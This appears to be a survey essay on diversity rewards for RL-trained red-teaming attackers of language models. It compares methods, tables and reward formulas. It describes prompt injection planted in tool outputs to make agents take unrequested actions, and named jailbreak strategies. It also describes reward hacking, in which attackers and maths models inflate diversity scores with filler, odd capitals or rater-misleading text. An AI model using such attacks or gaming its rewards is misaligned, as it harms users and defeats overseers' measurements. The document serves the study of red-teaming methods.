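None of these tests used attacks, and none of the texts came from a model optimised to raise its diversity score. The tests show how well the scores measure diversity, but they give little evidence of how well the scores would work as rewards.

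### From measurement to reward

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong and colleagues made two of these scores part of the attacker's reward. For a prompt x and the target's reply y, their attacker maximised the average of

R(y) − β KL − λ_E log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

R(y) is a classifier's estimate of how toxic the reply is, and π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x. B₁ is the negative of the prompt's Self-BLEU against every earlier prompt from the same training run, and B₂ is the negative of its cosine similarity to them. A prompt's reward therefore falls each time the attacker repeats it, and a successful attack unlike any earlier prompt now gets a higher reward than a successful copy.

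An attacker can produce novel text by writing nonsense, so the reward also needs terms that keep the text readable. The KL penalty helps by keeping the attacker close to the ordinary language model it started as, a small version of GPT-2. For targets that follow instructions, Hong and colleagues also subtracted a public classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt was gibberish. The term with log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which instead encourages more random output.

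The attacker found at least as many toxic replies as one without the novelty terms, and its prompts were more diverse by both Self-BLEU and embeddings. The entropy bonus alone left Self-BLEU diversity unchanged, and raising the sampling temperature helped less than rewarding novelty. When an earlier method rewarded variety in the target's replies, the attacker kept asking nearly the same question and collected different answers. Hong and colleagues' evidence for greater diversity comes mainly from the two kinds of score they also used in the reward, along with selected examples.

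Newer systems still use both Self-BLEU and cosine similarity. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a target and a judge in turn, and uses both measures to penalise attacks that resemble earlier successful ones. The penalty grows exponentially with the similarity score. The paper measures diversity as one minus the average of the same two scores. It also tests versions without the penalty, without the alternating training, and without either.

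| Attacker's training | Diversity score | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Alternating, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Attacker only, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker only, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The least diverse attacker did best against the weaker target and almost never succeeded against the stronger one (Tan and colleagues give a success rate of 0.2% in their table but 2.8% in their text). This result supports the case for variety better than the diversity scores do, because the penalty did not include success against a second target.

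Most of the gain in diversity came from alternating the training, and the penalty added little. But Tan and colleagues made this comparison at the fourth training iteration, and their main attacker went on to sixteen, so the result may not conflict with Tava's finding that training the target only delays the narrowing. In Tava's follow-up, training the target also appeared to protect diversity at the halfway point, but the difference had almost vanished by the end.

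## How attackers raise diversity scores without new attacks

A diversity reward is meant to make an attacker try new ideas. Both Hong and colleagues and Tan and colleagues judged their diversity rewards mainly by the same scores they had used as rewards. Wen and colleagues also read the attacks and found that the attacker often kept the same idea and changed the text around it.

They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the attacker, using GRPO on 310 tasks from InjecAgent. In this benchmark, text planted in a tool's output is meant to make an AI agent do something its user never asked for, such as unlocking a door. A program checked whether the target took that action with the right details, so the success figures do not depend on a judge's opinion.

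### Higher scores, same attack

Wen and colleagues trained one attacker for success alone and others with a diversity score as an extra reward, then measured all of them in four ways. In the table, lower similarity means more varied attacks. The language-model rating is the share of attack pairs that GPT-4o-mini judged to use the same strategy.

| Diversity reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding similarity | Language-model rating | Attack success |
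|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language-model rating | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding similarity | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |
| Bare instruction, no attacker | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |

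Every attacker improved greatly on the score it was paid for, and success never fell below 97%. On these numbers, diversity looks almost free.

The prompts themselves looked much less varied. The attacker with the BLEU reward scattered capital letters through its text and swapped words, which breaks up matching word sequences. The attacker with the embedding reward put an irrelevant question in front of the instruction. Two of the printed examples are identical apart from this question and one adjective. In one, the question is why people in ancient civilisations wore socks to bed, and in the other it is about a farmer who wears a watch while driving in reverse.

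The table shows some of this. Rewarding low BLEU scores cut the BLEU score from 0.56 to 0.02, a nearly perfect result on that metric alone. But embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72, so by that measure the attacks had become more alike.

The language-model rater's results are more worrying, because it was the only one of the four measures that compared strategies directly. It classed 96% of pairs from the attacker without a diversity reward as the same strategy, so it could recognise near-copies. The figure was only 1% for the attacker with the embedding reward, which had never trained against the rater, and 2% for the attacker with the BERTScore reward. A tester who kept the rater out of training to use it as an independent check would have passed both attackers as diverse.

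### Why an irrelevant question works

An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with attacks on 50 harmful requests, using two lists of strategies and two embedding models. Attacks that shared both a request and a strategy had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7. Changing only the strategy lowered it by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. An attacker rewarded for embedding distance therefore gains two to five times as much from a new subject as from a new strategy. The attacker can't change the request, but it can add a second subject to the prompt.

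A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose each prompt's vector is the sum of a part of length a for the attack, which all prompts share, and a part of length b for the filler. If the filler parts are at right angles to the attack and to one another, the similarity of any two prompts is

cos = a² / (a² + b²)

With no filler, the similarity is 1. It falls to 0.5 when the two parts are equally long and to 0.2 when the filler part is twice as long, though the attack hasn't changed.

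The attacker with two diversity rewards reached an embedding similarity of 0.18, lower than the 0.27 for bare instructions. Those instructions almost certainly had different goals, because two copies of the same one would have a BLEU score near 1. By this measure, the attacker's prompts were less alike than plain requests for unrelated actions. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes the general point that prompts can have distant embeddings without varying in attack style or kind of risk.

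The same thing happens outside red-teaming. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the problem. The model often raised this share by writing in another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt averaged 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a model trained for correctness alone. Wrong answers received no reward, however unusual they were, so rewarding diversity only in successful outputs does not by itself prevent this kind of reward hacking.

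### What the inspection leaves open

Wen and colleagues did not count how many attacks shared a strategy. They say that the attacks "often do not look genuinely diverse" and print two examples each from the attacker with no diversity reward, the one with the BLEU reward and the one with the embedding reward, but none from the other three. The results for the attacker trained against the language-model rater are especially hard to interpret. Its rating fell from 0.96 to 0.00 while its embedding similarity barely changed, which could mean that it found new strategies on the same subject or that it found a way to mislead the rater.

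The evidence that the rater failed is also slightly weaker than it seems. The rater's instructions said that the two attacks had the same goal, but the bare-instruction figures suggest that the goals differed. That mismatch may explain some of the "different" verdicts, but it can't explain all of them, since the rater still classed nearly all the unrewarded attacker's pairs as the same.

The target was probably easy to attack. The bare instruction worked 31% of the time, which matches Wen and colleagues' figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without added defences. Against their nine other targets, it worked 0% to 2% of the time. A target this weak probably obeys many versions of an attack, including those padded with nonsense. A stronger target might ignore a padded attack, and the success reward would then discourage padding. The attacker might respond by finding new strategies or just stop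 varying its attacks, but the experiment doesn't show which.

The method could find other strategies, since separate training runs without a diversity reward settled on different approaches, one polite and another commanding. But filler seems to have been an easier way for a single attacker to earn a diversity reward.

Counting the strategies attackers use would largely settle whether higher diversity scores reflect new attacks, and Wen and colleagues have released the scripts for the diversity experiments. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) provides one method. The researchers had GPT-4o label each attack with its dominant strategy from a list of 35, then calculated the entropy H of the labels, which is higher when attacks are spread more evenly over more strategies. The effective number of strategies, 2^H, was 4.6 for their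 attacker, which trained alongside its target, and 1.9 for the attacker they compared it with. This method still relies on a language model to classify attacks, but adding an odd question to an attack should not change its label, provided the classifier ignores the question.

### How a tiny bonus can control an update

The attackers in Wen and colleagues' work kept succeeding, but a diversity reward can also draw an attacker away from attacks that succeed. The way GRPO calculates advantages makes this easier than one would expect from the size of the reward.

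Suppose the reward for an attack is

r = s + λd

Here s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the diversity score, and λ is a small weight. If every attack in a group fails, s is always 0. The mean reward is then λ times the mean diversity d̄, and the standard deviation of the rewards is λ times the standard deviation of the diversity scores, σ. The advantage is

A = (λd − λd̄) / (λσ) = (d − d̄) / σ

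The weight λ cancels out, so a tester who makes it ten times smaller to reduce the influence of diversity does not change the update from this group.

If all eight attacks in a group fail, seven with a diversity score of 0.40 and one with 0.48, and λ is 0.01, the unusual attack earns only 0.0008 more than the others. But its advantage is +2.65, the same as the only successful attack in a group of eight would get if reward depended on success alone. Training therefore reinforces a slightly unusual failure as strongly as it would a rare success.

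If one of the seven ordinary attacks succeeds, it gets about +2.65, while the unusual failure gets −0.376 and the other failures get −0.378. The bonus has almost no effect in this group because the difference between success and failure dominates the standard deviation. The same λ had more than a thousand times as much effect when every attack failed.

The weight also cancels when every attack succeeds, since adding 1 to all the rewards changes neither the differences between them nor their standard deviation. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for groups in which all of a model's answers agree. This case is closer to what red-teamers want because the bonus ranks only attacks that work, though it may still rank the one with the strangest filler highest.

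Many training programs add a small constant to the denominator, so the cancellation is only approximate. A typical value is one millionth, which makes little difference in the example because λσ is about 0.00026, or 260 times as large.

How much this matters depends on how often whole groups fail. If attempts are independent and succeed 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no success. That falls to 43% at a success rate of 10%, and to 0.4% at 50%. The attacker learns nothing from these groups without a bonus, but with one it learns to be different. Such groups are most common early in training and against the hardest targets. Wen and colleagues' untrained attacker already succeeded 25% of the time against undefended Llama, which would leave only about 10% of groups without a success. If that was the target in the diversity experiments, it may explain why the diversity rewards had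 so little downside there.

### Bonuses that displaced success

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) derives the same cancellation and tests it on language-model agents. The agents carried out household tasks in a text-based simulator, earning a large reward for finishing and a small bonus based on how well they predicted their next observation. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model.

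| Training | Tasks completed at the end |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 49.5% |
| Bonus with a weight of 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01 | 0% to 1% |
| Bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Bonus, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |

Changing the weight tenfold made no difference, as expected from the algebra. The agents ended up in familiar situations where their predictions were nearly perfect but they completed almost nothing. Removing one division from the calculation restored normal performance, which is strong evidence that the division was necessary for the collapse.

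Wang also tried a random bonus that had the same spread but that the agents could not influence. Performance fell to 23.4%, but training did not collapse completely. Complete collapse seems to require a bonus that the model can learn to collect, and an attacker can learn to collect a diversity bonus. However, Wang ran most of these conditions only once, and household tasks differ greatly from red-teaming. Wang's program also compared individual steps instead of whole attempts, so the sizes of the advantages don't carry over.

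Wen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a reward for format. Their attacker had to put its prompt between two markers, because without this rule it sometimes produced extremely long or repetitive text. They first added a reward for correct formatting, whether or not the attack succeeded. The attacker soon concentrated on the format and had a low success rate, "even with a small weight on this reward". They fixed this by rewarding only attacks that both succeeded and followed the format.

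The cancellation is a likely but incomplete explanation. When every attack in a group fails but some follow the format, the format bonus determines the whole update. But once every attack in the group follows the format, the bonus is the same for all of them and stops affecting the update, so the attacker should be able to learn from any successes. It may by then have lost the variety it needed to find one, but Wen and colleagues do not report enough about these runs to tell.

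Padmakumar and colleagues also rewarded correct formatting but did not have this problem. Their usual scheme gave −0.2 for a badly formatted attack, 0 for a well-formatted failure and 1 for a success. One difference is that their untrained attacker succeeded 34% of the time on the kinds of goal used in training. It wrote five attacks per prompt, so if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, only about 13% of these groups of five would have had no success. Wen and colleagues' untrained attacker succeeded at most 3% of the time against all but one of their targets, so most groups for those targets would have had no success.

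The most direct evidence from red-teaming comes from Song and colleagues, who trained an attacker for multi-turn conversations. Their system normally rewards diversity only when an attack passes an effectiveness threshold. When they lowered that threshold to zero, the diversity score rose from 0.259 to 0.321, the highest of the versions they compared, and the success rate of single attempts fell from 66.7% to 41.3%, the lowest.

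This happened even though the weight does not cancel in their system, which calculates separate advantages for success and diversity before adding them together. Raising the weight in this system lowered the success rate. With the threshold back in place and the diversity weights at about a third of their usual level, at least one of five attempts succeeded for each of the 30 test requests. The share of requests with a success was 93.3% at the usual level and 73.3% at about twice that level. Each request accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so only the drop from 93.3% to 73.3% is large enough to take seriously.

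### One diversity reward, two outcomes

Padmakumar and colleagues got very different results from the same diversity reward in two settings. They wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language, including goals it had not trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B on 15 goals, such as drawing out insults or product keys, and held back six, including malware and code that imports nonexistent software packages. For each training goal, a larger model wrote five yes-or-no questions, which a judge used to decide whether an attack had worked. For the held-back goals, they used garak's detectors instead.

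The best attacker trained without a diversity reward succeeded 85% of the time on the training goals, up from 34% before training. On the held-back goals, its success rate rose from 21% to 29%. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, and the researchers tried to correct this by rewarding attacks with low cosine similarity to a fixed set that the untrained model had written.

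Adding a diversity reward worked fairly well in one setting. The attacker trained for one pass through the data against another copy of Qwen3-8B, which also served as the judge. It did slightly worse on the training goals but better on the held-back ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. In the other setting, the researchers used the target, judge and longer training that had given the best results without a diversity reward. They report that training "completely collapses", with extremely low success on the training goals.

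They could not explain the collapse. They ran each setting once and lacked the computing power to try other weights. The cancellation might have contributed, but so might the reward settings. They weighted success and diversity equally, and their description of these runs gives the reward for a success as 0.2, compared with 1 in their main experiments. If 0.2 is correct, an attack that failed but scored much better on diversity could have earned more than a successful one, even in a mixed group.

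The fixed reference set is another weakness, because an attacker can move away from old attacks by writing the same new thing every time. This reward is higher for attacks unlike the starting model's, and it does not penalise repetition. In the successful setting, the attacks did become less similar to one another, though the researchers measured this with the same embedding model used in the reward. When they read the attacks, they could not find any new features that the diversity reward had added.

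The better results on the held-out goals are harder to dismiss, because they were measured without the diversity score. Even a crude reward for distance may have kept the attacker from overfitting to the training goals, but with one run per condition, this is only a possibility.

### If the attacks still work

One could object that superficial variety does no harm as long as the attacks succeed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the target took the forbidden action at least 97% of the time, so nearly every prompt exposed a real failure. Varied filler might even help in training a target to resist. A target that sees thousands of attacks with the same opening could learn to refuse only that opening. If the capitals, wording and irrelevant questions keep changing, the target has to recognise the instruction itself.

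This is a reasonable defence of the individual attacks, but testers use a diversity score to describe the whole set. A low similarity score suggests that the attacker searched widely, when it may have used only one strategy. Song and colleagues found that the strategies behind successful attacks differed between models. The most common was fictional framing against GPT-5-mini and requests for step-by-step instructions against Claude Opus 4.6. For each model, the ten most common strategies accounted for only about half of all uses. An attacker that repeats one strategy with different filler would miss most of these weaknesses.

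*TRIDENT* (2025) compared three sets of attacks for defence training by training copies of Llama-3.1-8B on them. The sets made the same harmful requests, with equal variety in wording and types of harm, but two each used a single method of disguising the requests and the third used many. The model trained on many methods was the safest. Because wording was equally varied in all three sets, the difference came from the methods, but the experiment can't show that varied wording is useless. Models trained on one method also became more resistant to some similar methods.

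A developer who wants only varied filler can use a simple program to add random questions and capital letters to existing attacks, which takes very little compute. Reinforcement learning needs much more compute to get the same result. Once filler has given the attacker a nearly perfect diversity score, it also has little incentive to find new strategies, because they would barely raise the score.

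## Diversity rewards that are harder to game

Attack models could earn diversity rewards with failed attacks or by adding filler, which counted as a difference. Most of the later designs fix one of these problems by changing when the attacker earns the reward or what kind of difference earns it. Another design stops maximising the reward altogether.

### Paying only for success

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, state the logic most clearly, for models that solve mathematics problems. They give a bonus for unusual answers only if the answer is correct, and they cap it:

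r′ = r + λ × min(d, σ) × r

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the answer's diversity score, σ is the cap and λ is a weight that shrinks during training. The diversity score is either the answer's average difference in wording from the other answers in its group (1 − BLEU) or the share of its formulas that appear in no other answer.

When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and accuracy fell badly. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. When they gave the bonus only to correct answers, their best version averaged 43.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 for a standard GRPO method.

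The condition also stops a tiny bonus from determining GRPO's update when every attempt in a group fails, because every reward is then zero. If every attempt succeeds, λ still cancels, so lowering this weight has no effect. The cap helps in this case because the bonuses are equal once all the answers reach σ, and the model then gains nothing from making them stranger.

Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight λ. This is hard to accept, because their own derivation makes the total bonus proportional to the diversity of the finished answer. The protection comes from the condition, since without it a large enough λ would make an unusual wrong answer score higher than an ordinary correct one.

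*MJ* (2026), which trains attackers for multi-turn conversations, applies the same condition to red-teaming. Its optional bonus goes only to attacks whose reward passes a threshold:

d = log [det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

L is the table of inner products between the embeddings of all prompts in the group, and L₋ᵢ is the same table without prompt i. If the embeddings have length 1, a prompt whose embedding is at right angles to all the others gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. In a group of eight identical prompts, each gets log(9/8), or about 0.12.

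An attacker could still earn this bonus by putting an irrelevant question in front of a working attack. The condition is also only as reliable as the judge that applies it. Bullwinkel and colleagues multiply the score for an attacker's prompt by a rating of how faithful it is to the assigned goal, so an off-target prompt earns almost nothing. But GPT-4.1 supplies every rating, and a prompt that misleads it could raise several ratings at once.

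### Success as a threshold

A tester has little reason to prefer a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, therefore maximise diversity and require only that toxicity reach a set level. Leaving out a similar requirement for readable text, their objective is

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: E[D(x)] − λ(t − E[R(y)])

D is the diversity reward for a prompt plus the usual terms that keep the attacker fluent and varied. R is the toxicity of the reply, and t is the threshold the testers need it to reach. The weight λ rises while average toxicity is below t and falls while it is above t, so the attacker gains little by raising toxicity past t.

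Zhao and colleagues also changed how the reward measures novelty. Hong and colleagues had averaged each prompt's similarity to all earlier ones, which lets an attacker find one outlier and repeat it. Suppose a new prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 1,000 earlier prompts. After the attacker has written it ten times, its average similarity to the history is still only 0.11. Zhao and colleagues average over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts, which gives a similarity of 0.66 after ten copies and 1 after sixteen.

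The table compares attackers with similar success rates. Higher diversity scores are better, and each figure is an average of three runs.

| Attacker | Success | Wording diversity (Self-BLEU) | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Hong and colleagues' reward | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Hong and colleagues' reward, lower weight on toxicity | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
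| Threshold of 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |

Diversity of wording improves substantially at the higher success rate, but embedding distance improves only slightly at both success rates. Both measures also closely resemble the rewards.

The threshold applies to the attacker's average score, not to each attack. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the success rates were 49%, 69% and 87%. This suggests that most replies scored near 0 or near 1, and that the attacker met a lower threshold by failing more often rather than by finding milder harms. Failed attacks can still earn the diversity reward, but the diversity results include only successful attacks, so failures did not inflate them directly.

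Zhao and colleagues expected a threshold to reduce overoptimisation, and tested this by scoring the attacks with a classifier not used in training. Their attacker did better on this classifier than the other attackers did at similar training success rates. But the classifier, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, is built for Danish text and the attacks were in English, so the result is only weak evidence that a threshold reduces overoptimisation.

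A threshold cannot correct the judge's errors. A harmless reply that the judge scores at 0.99 still meets the threshold, and the attacker won't search for harms that the judge fails to detect. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a safety classifier that covered more topics, their attacker found cybersecurity attacks it had not found before.

### Varied goals first, then varied style

In Beutel and colleagues' two-step system, a language model writes thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question as its success test. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and earns more for attempts unlike its earlier ones. The reward multiplies four scores, so that the attacker cannot neglect any of them:

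R = success × closeness to an example attack × diversity × brevity

The closeness score applies only to the first attempt and the diversity score only to later ones. To measure style separately from subject, they subtract the part of each embedding that lies along the directions of the goals:

style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

diversity = 1 − the highest similarity between style(p) and the style of any earlier attempt

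φ(p) is the prompt's embedding and P is the matrix that projects it onto the space spanned by the goals' embeddings. Changing the goal should no longer raise the score much. Adding a second subject can still raise it, because the embedding of an irrelevant question mostly lies outside that space.

Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they included brevity in the reward. But the brevity score never falls below 0.5, so padding reduces the reward by at most half. An attacker still gains if the padding more than doubles its diversity score.

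In one experiment, the attackers tried to make GPT-4 Turbo give unsafe replies. "Flagged as unsafe" is the share of attacks that OpenAI's moderation classifier counted as successful, and "Goal achieved" is the share that succeeded when judged by the question specific to their goal.

| Attacker | Flagged as unsafe | Goal achieved | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation score only | 96% | 0% | 0.05 |
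| Hong and colleagues' novelty reward | 69% | 1% | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 15% | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 3% | 0.48 |

The last attacker has the highest style diversity, the measure it trained on, but almost never achieves its goal. This is because the success score averages the moderation score and the answer to the goal's question, so an attacker can ignore the goal and still get half the maximum score. Beutel and colleagues report that their attackers often did this. Multiplying the two scores, an alternative they mention, would have removed the incentive but might have made rewards too rare for the attacker to learn.

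The problem did not arise in the prompt-injection experiment, where the goal's question alone determined success. The attacker with the style reward succeeded 35% of the time and had a style diversity of 0.62. When the reward was not restricted to style, the attacker succeeded 42% of the time and had a style diversity of 0.50.

### Rewards for named strategies

An irrelevant question should not earn anything if the reward depends on a list of strategies. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* combines 14 categories of risk, such as violent crime or privacy, with 11 attack styles, such as role play or emotional manipulation. This gives a grid of 154 cells. The training program assigns a cell to the attacker, whose reward is

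r(c, s, x) = E[p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × R(x, y)]

Here p(c | x, y) is the probability that the reply belongs to risk category c, p(s | x) is the probability that the prompt has style s, and R is toxicity. A toxic reply receives little reward if it is in the wrong category or its prompt is in the wrong style. Four attackers specialise in different styles, and a memory stores the most toxic prompts for each cell.

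Against Llama-3.1-8B, the method filled 96% of the cells, compared with 74% for the best competing method and 58% for reinforcement learning with no diversity reward. A cell counts as filled even if its prompt draws a harmless reply, so the sum of each cell's best toxicity score is more informative. The method scored 102.2 out of a possible 154 on this measure, compared with 80.2 and 64.2 for the other two.

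An attacker could learn to write prompts that GPT-4.1, the style judge, puts in the wrong cell. To check for this, the researchers had another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles. The method's total fell by 6%, to 96.2, while its rivals' totals fell by 11% and 14%. If the method's attackers had mainly exploited quirks of GPT-4.1, its total should have fallen further than its rivals' totals. The two judges may still share mistakes, and nobody compared their labels with human ones.

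The list allows superficial variety. Its styles include slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects, so an attacker could fill three cells by rewriting one request in three ways.

Song and colleagues combine named strategies with embedding distance. To stop the request from dominating the embeddings, they first remove the information that identifies it. They then reward an effective attack for being far from the others in its group and from its nearest neighbours among earlier attacks. A language model also labels the strategies in each turn of the conversation, and rare strategies earn more:

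R = −Σ pₖ log p̄ₖ + α Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is strategy k's share of the labels in one conversation, p̄ₖ is its average share in the group, and α is 0.3. If seven of eight successful conversations use only strategy A and one uses only B, each of the seven scores 0.13 and the eighth scores 2.08.

Song and colleagues trained their attacker against Llama-3.1-8B, then tested its attacks on newer models. They counted strategies using a separate list of 397 entries that had played no part in the reward, which makes the results better evidence than a higher score on the training reward. For the same number of successful attacks, their attacker used more strategies than SEMA, an attacker trained for success alone: 1.9 times as many on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Success did not suffer overall. With ten attempts per request, their attacker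 succeeded on 71.0% of one benchmark's requests against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24.4% for SEMA. On the same benchmark, SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini, by 26.9% to 20.0%.

The count includes every strategy that appears in a successful conversation, whether or not it helped. The training reward has the same weakness. Song and colleagues deliberately let an attacker add a neglected strategy to one turn without giving up the one that works. Suppose all eight conversations rely on strategy A, but one of them uses strategy B in the last of its five turns. That conversation scores 0.61 and the others 0.03, even if B contributed nothing. An attacker could therefore add a useless strategy to raise its reward, just as it could add an irrelevant question, though the labeller would have to recognise the addition as a strategy.

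Fixed lists also cannot reward ideas missing from them, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. A conversation with no recognised strategy earns no strategy reward, although it can still earn the distance reward. The labeller found no recognised strategy in at most 1.17% of cases, but new strategies may have been more common than that, since it may have labelled them as familiar ones.

*PIPETTE* replaces the fixed list with a dictionary learned from the attacks. It breaks each attack into reusable components and rewards a successful attack when the components found so far cannot explain it. The dictionary has to keep growing, or the attacker could collect the reward repeatedly for one new idea. This method can reward strategies that nobody has named, but some components may be filler, since a component is only a recurring pattern in the attacks.

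### Sampling in proportion to reward

The methods so far add something to a reward that the attacker still maximises. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) instead trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) / Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If there were only two prompts, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, a GFlowNet would write them 60% and 40% of the time, whereas a maximiser would end up writing only the one with the higher reward.

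Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, and poor estimates of Z make training unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing prompts in pairs, because Z cancels in the ratio:

loss = [log(π(x₁) / π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

The loss for a pair is zero when the attacker's probabilities have the same ratio as the rewards. Training also skips pairs with similar rewards, since small differences may be noise. At the main setting, it skips any pair in which the larger reward is less than about 1.65 times the smaller.

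They drew 1,024 prompts from each attacker and grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. Their attacker had a success rate of 92.6% and produced 134 groups. An earlier GFlowNet had a success rate of 93.8% but produced about 18 groups, and PPO had a success rate of 91.7% and produced three.

Proportional sampling is sensitive to the judge's errors, including small ones that would not affect a maximiser. Suppose there are 100 real attacks with a reward of 0.9 and 10,000 meaningless strings that the judge scores at 0.2. The strings have a total reward of 2,000 and the attacks 90, so a perfectly trained attacker would write nonsense 96% of the time. Kwon and colleagues ran into this problem when their classifier scored gibberish at about 0.2 to 0.3. With the raw reward, neither their method nor the older one found any successful attacks.

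To filter out gibberish, Kwon and colleagues remove the reward from any prompt whose seven least likely words or word pieces are too improbable on average, according to a reference model. This does not filter out fluent prompts that the classifier wrongly flags, and they say that their method does not fix the classifier's biases. When they scored the attacks with a different classifier, ShieldGemma, the success rate stayed at 93.6% and the number of distinct groups fell to 107, so most of the results do not depend on the quirks of one classifier.

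Sampling texts in proportion to reward can also favour some strategies over others, because an idea that works in 1,000 wordings gets far more of the samples than one that works in ten. Kwon and colleagues print six example prompts in their comparison with other methods, and all six ask for a humorous or catchy name, title or slogan for something illicit or pornographic. Six examples cannot represent 134 groups, but they suggest that some groups differ in subject and share a strategy.

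### What an attacker can still exploit

| Method | What earns a reward | Who or what labels it | What remains exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Unusual correct answers, up to a cap | An answer checker and a count of shared words or formulas | Odd wording around a correct answer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Distance from similar earlier prompts, with average toxicity above a threshold | A toxicity classifier and an embedding model | Filler, false verdicts and novel attacks that fail |
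| Beutel and colleagues | Success at a given goal in a new style | A moderation classifier, a language model and an embedding model | Padding, and unsafe replies unrelated to the goal |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | Toxic replies in an assigned category and style | A safety classifier and a language model | Superficial styles and mislabelled prompts |
| Song and colleagues | Effective attacks with rare strategies and distant embeddings | Language models and an embedding model | Token strategies that do no work |
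| *PIPETTE* | Successful attacks that known components cannot explain | A check of the agent's actions and a learned dictionary | Components that are not strategies |
| Kwon and colleagues | Every readable prompt, in proportion to its toxicity | A safety classifier and a reference model | Fluent false positives and many versions of one idea |

These designs can be combined. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, for instance, trains its attackers with a GFlowNet. Nobody can rank the designs from the published results, because the experiments used different targets, judges and measures of diversity.

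A more useful way to compare attackers is to train a target on one attacker's output and test it against another's, which doesn't require a diversity score. Kwon and colleagues did this with their own attacker and the earlier GFlowNet. A target trained on GFlowNet's attacks still failed against 22.5% of their attacks, while a target trained on their attacks failed against only 0.03% of GFlowNet's. Their attacks seem to cover nearly everything GFlowNet found and much more.

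*PIPETTE* used the same kind of test to compare two existing prompt-injection attackers on a small Qwen model. During training, Wen and colleagues' method succeeded 33% of the time and PISmith succeeded 69% of the time. The researchers then trained the model to resist each attacker and tried three unfamiliar attacks on it. The strongest succeeded 27.5% of the time after training on the output of Wen and colleagues' method and 47.5% after training on PISmith's. The researchers attribute part of the gap to PISmith's reuse of similar strategies, even though it rewards randomness in word choice.

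Against models trained with *PIPETTE*'s own attacks and defence method, attacks that adapted to the model over repeated attempts succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on one benchmark, depending on the model. The defence method is also new, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from the strategy reward.

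## Judge scores and harmful content

Most of these diversity rewards rely on a judge to decide which attacks succeeded.

### How judges are built

Some judges return a verdict on the target's reply, and others return a score that testers turn into a verdict with a threshold. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the main designs. The simplest is keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". HarmBench trains a classifier on labelled examples. Other judges are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. JailbreakBench asks the model for one overall verdict, while JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each.

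StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give its score as

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is convincingness. A refusal scores 0 and the most specific and convincing answer scores 1. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct.

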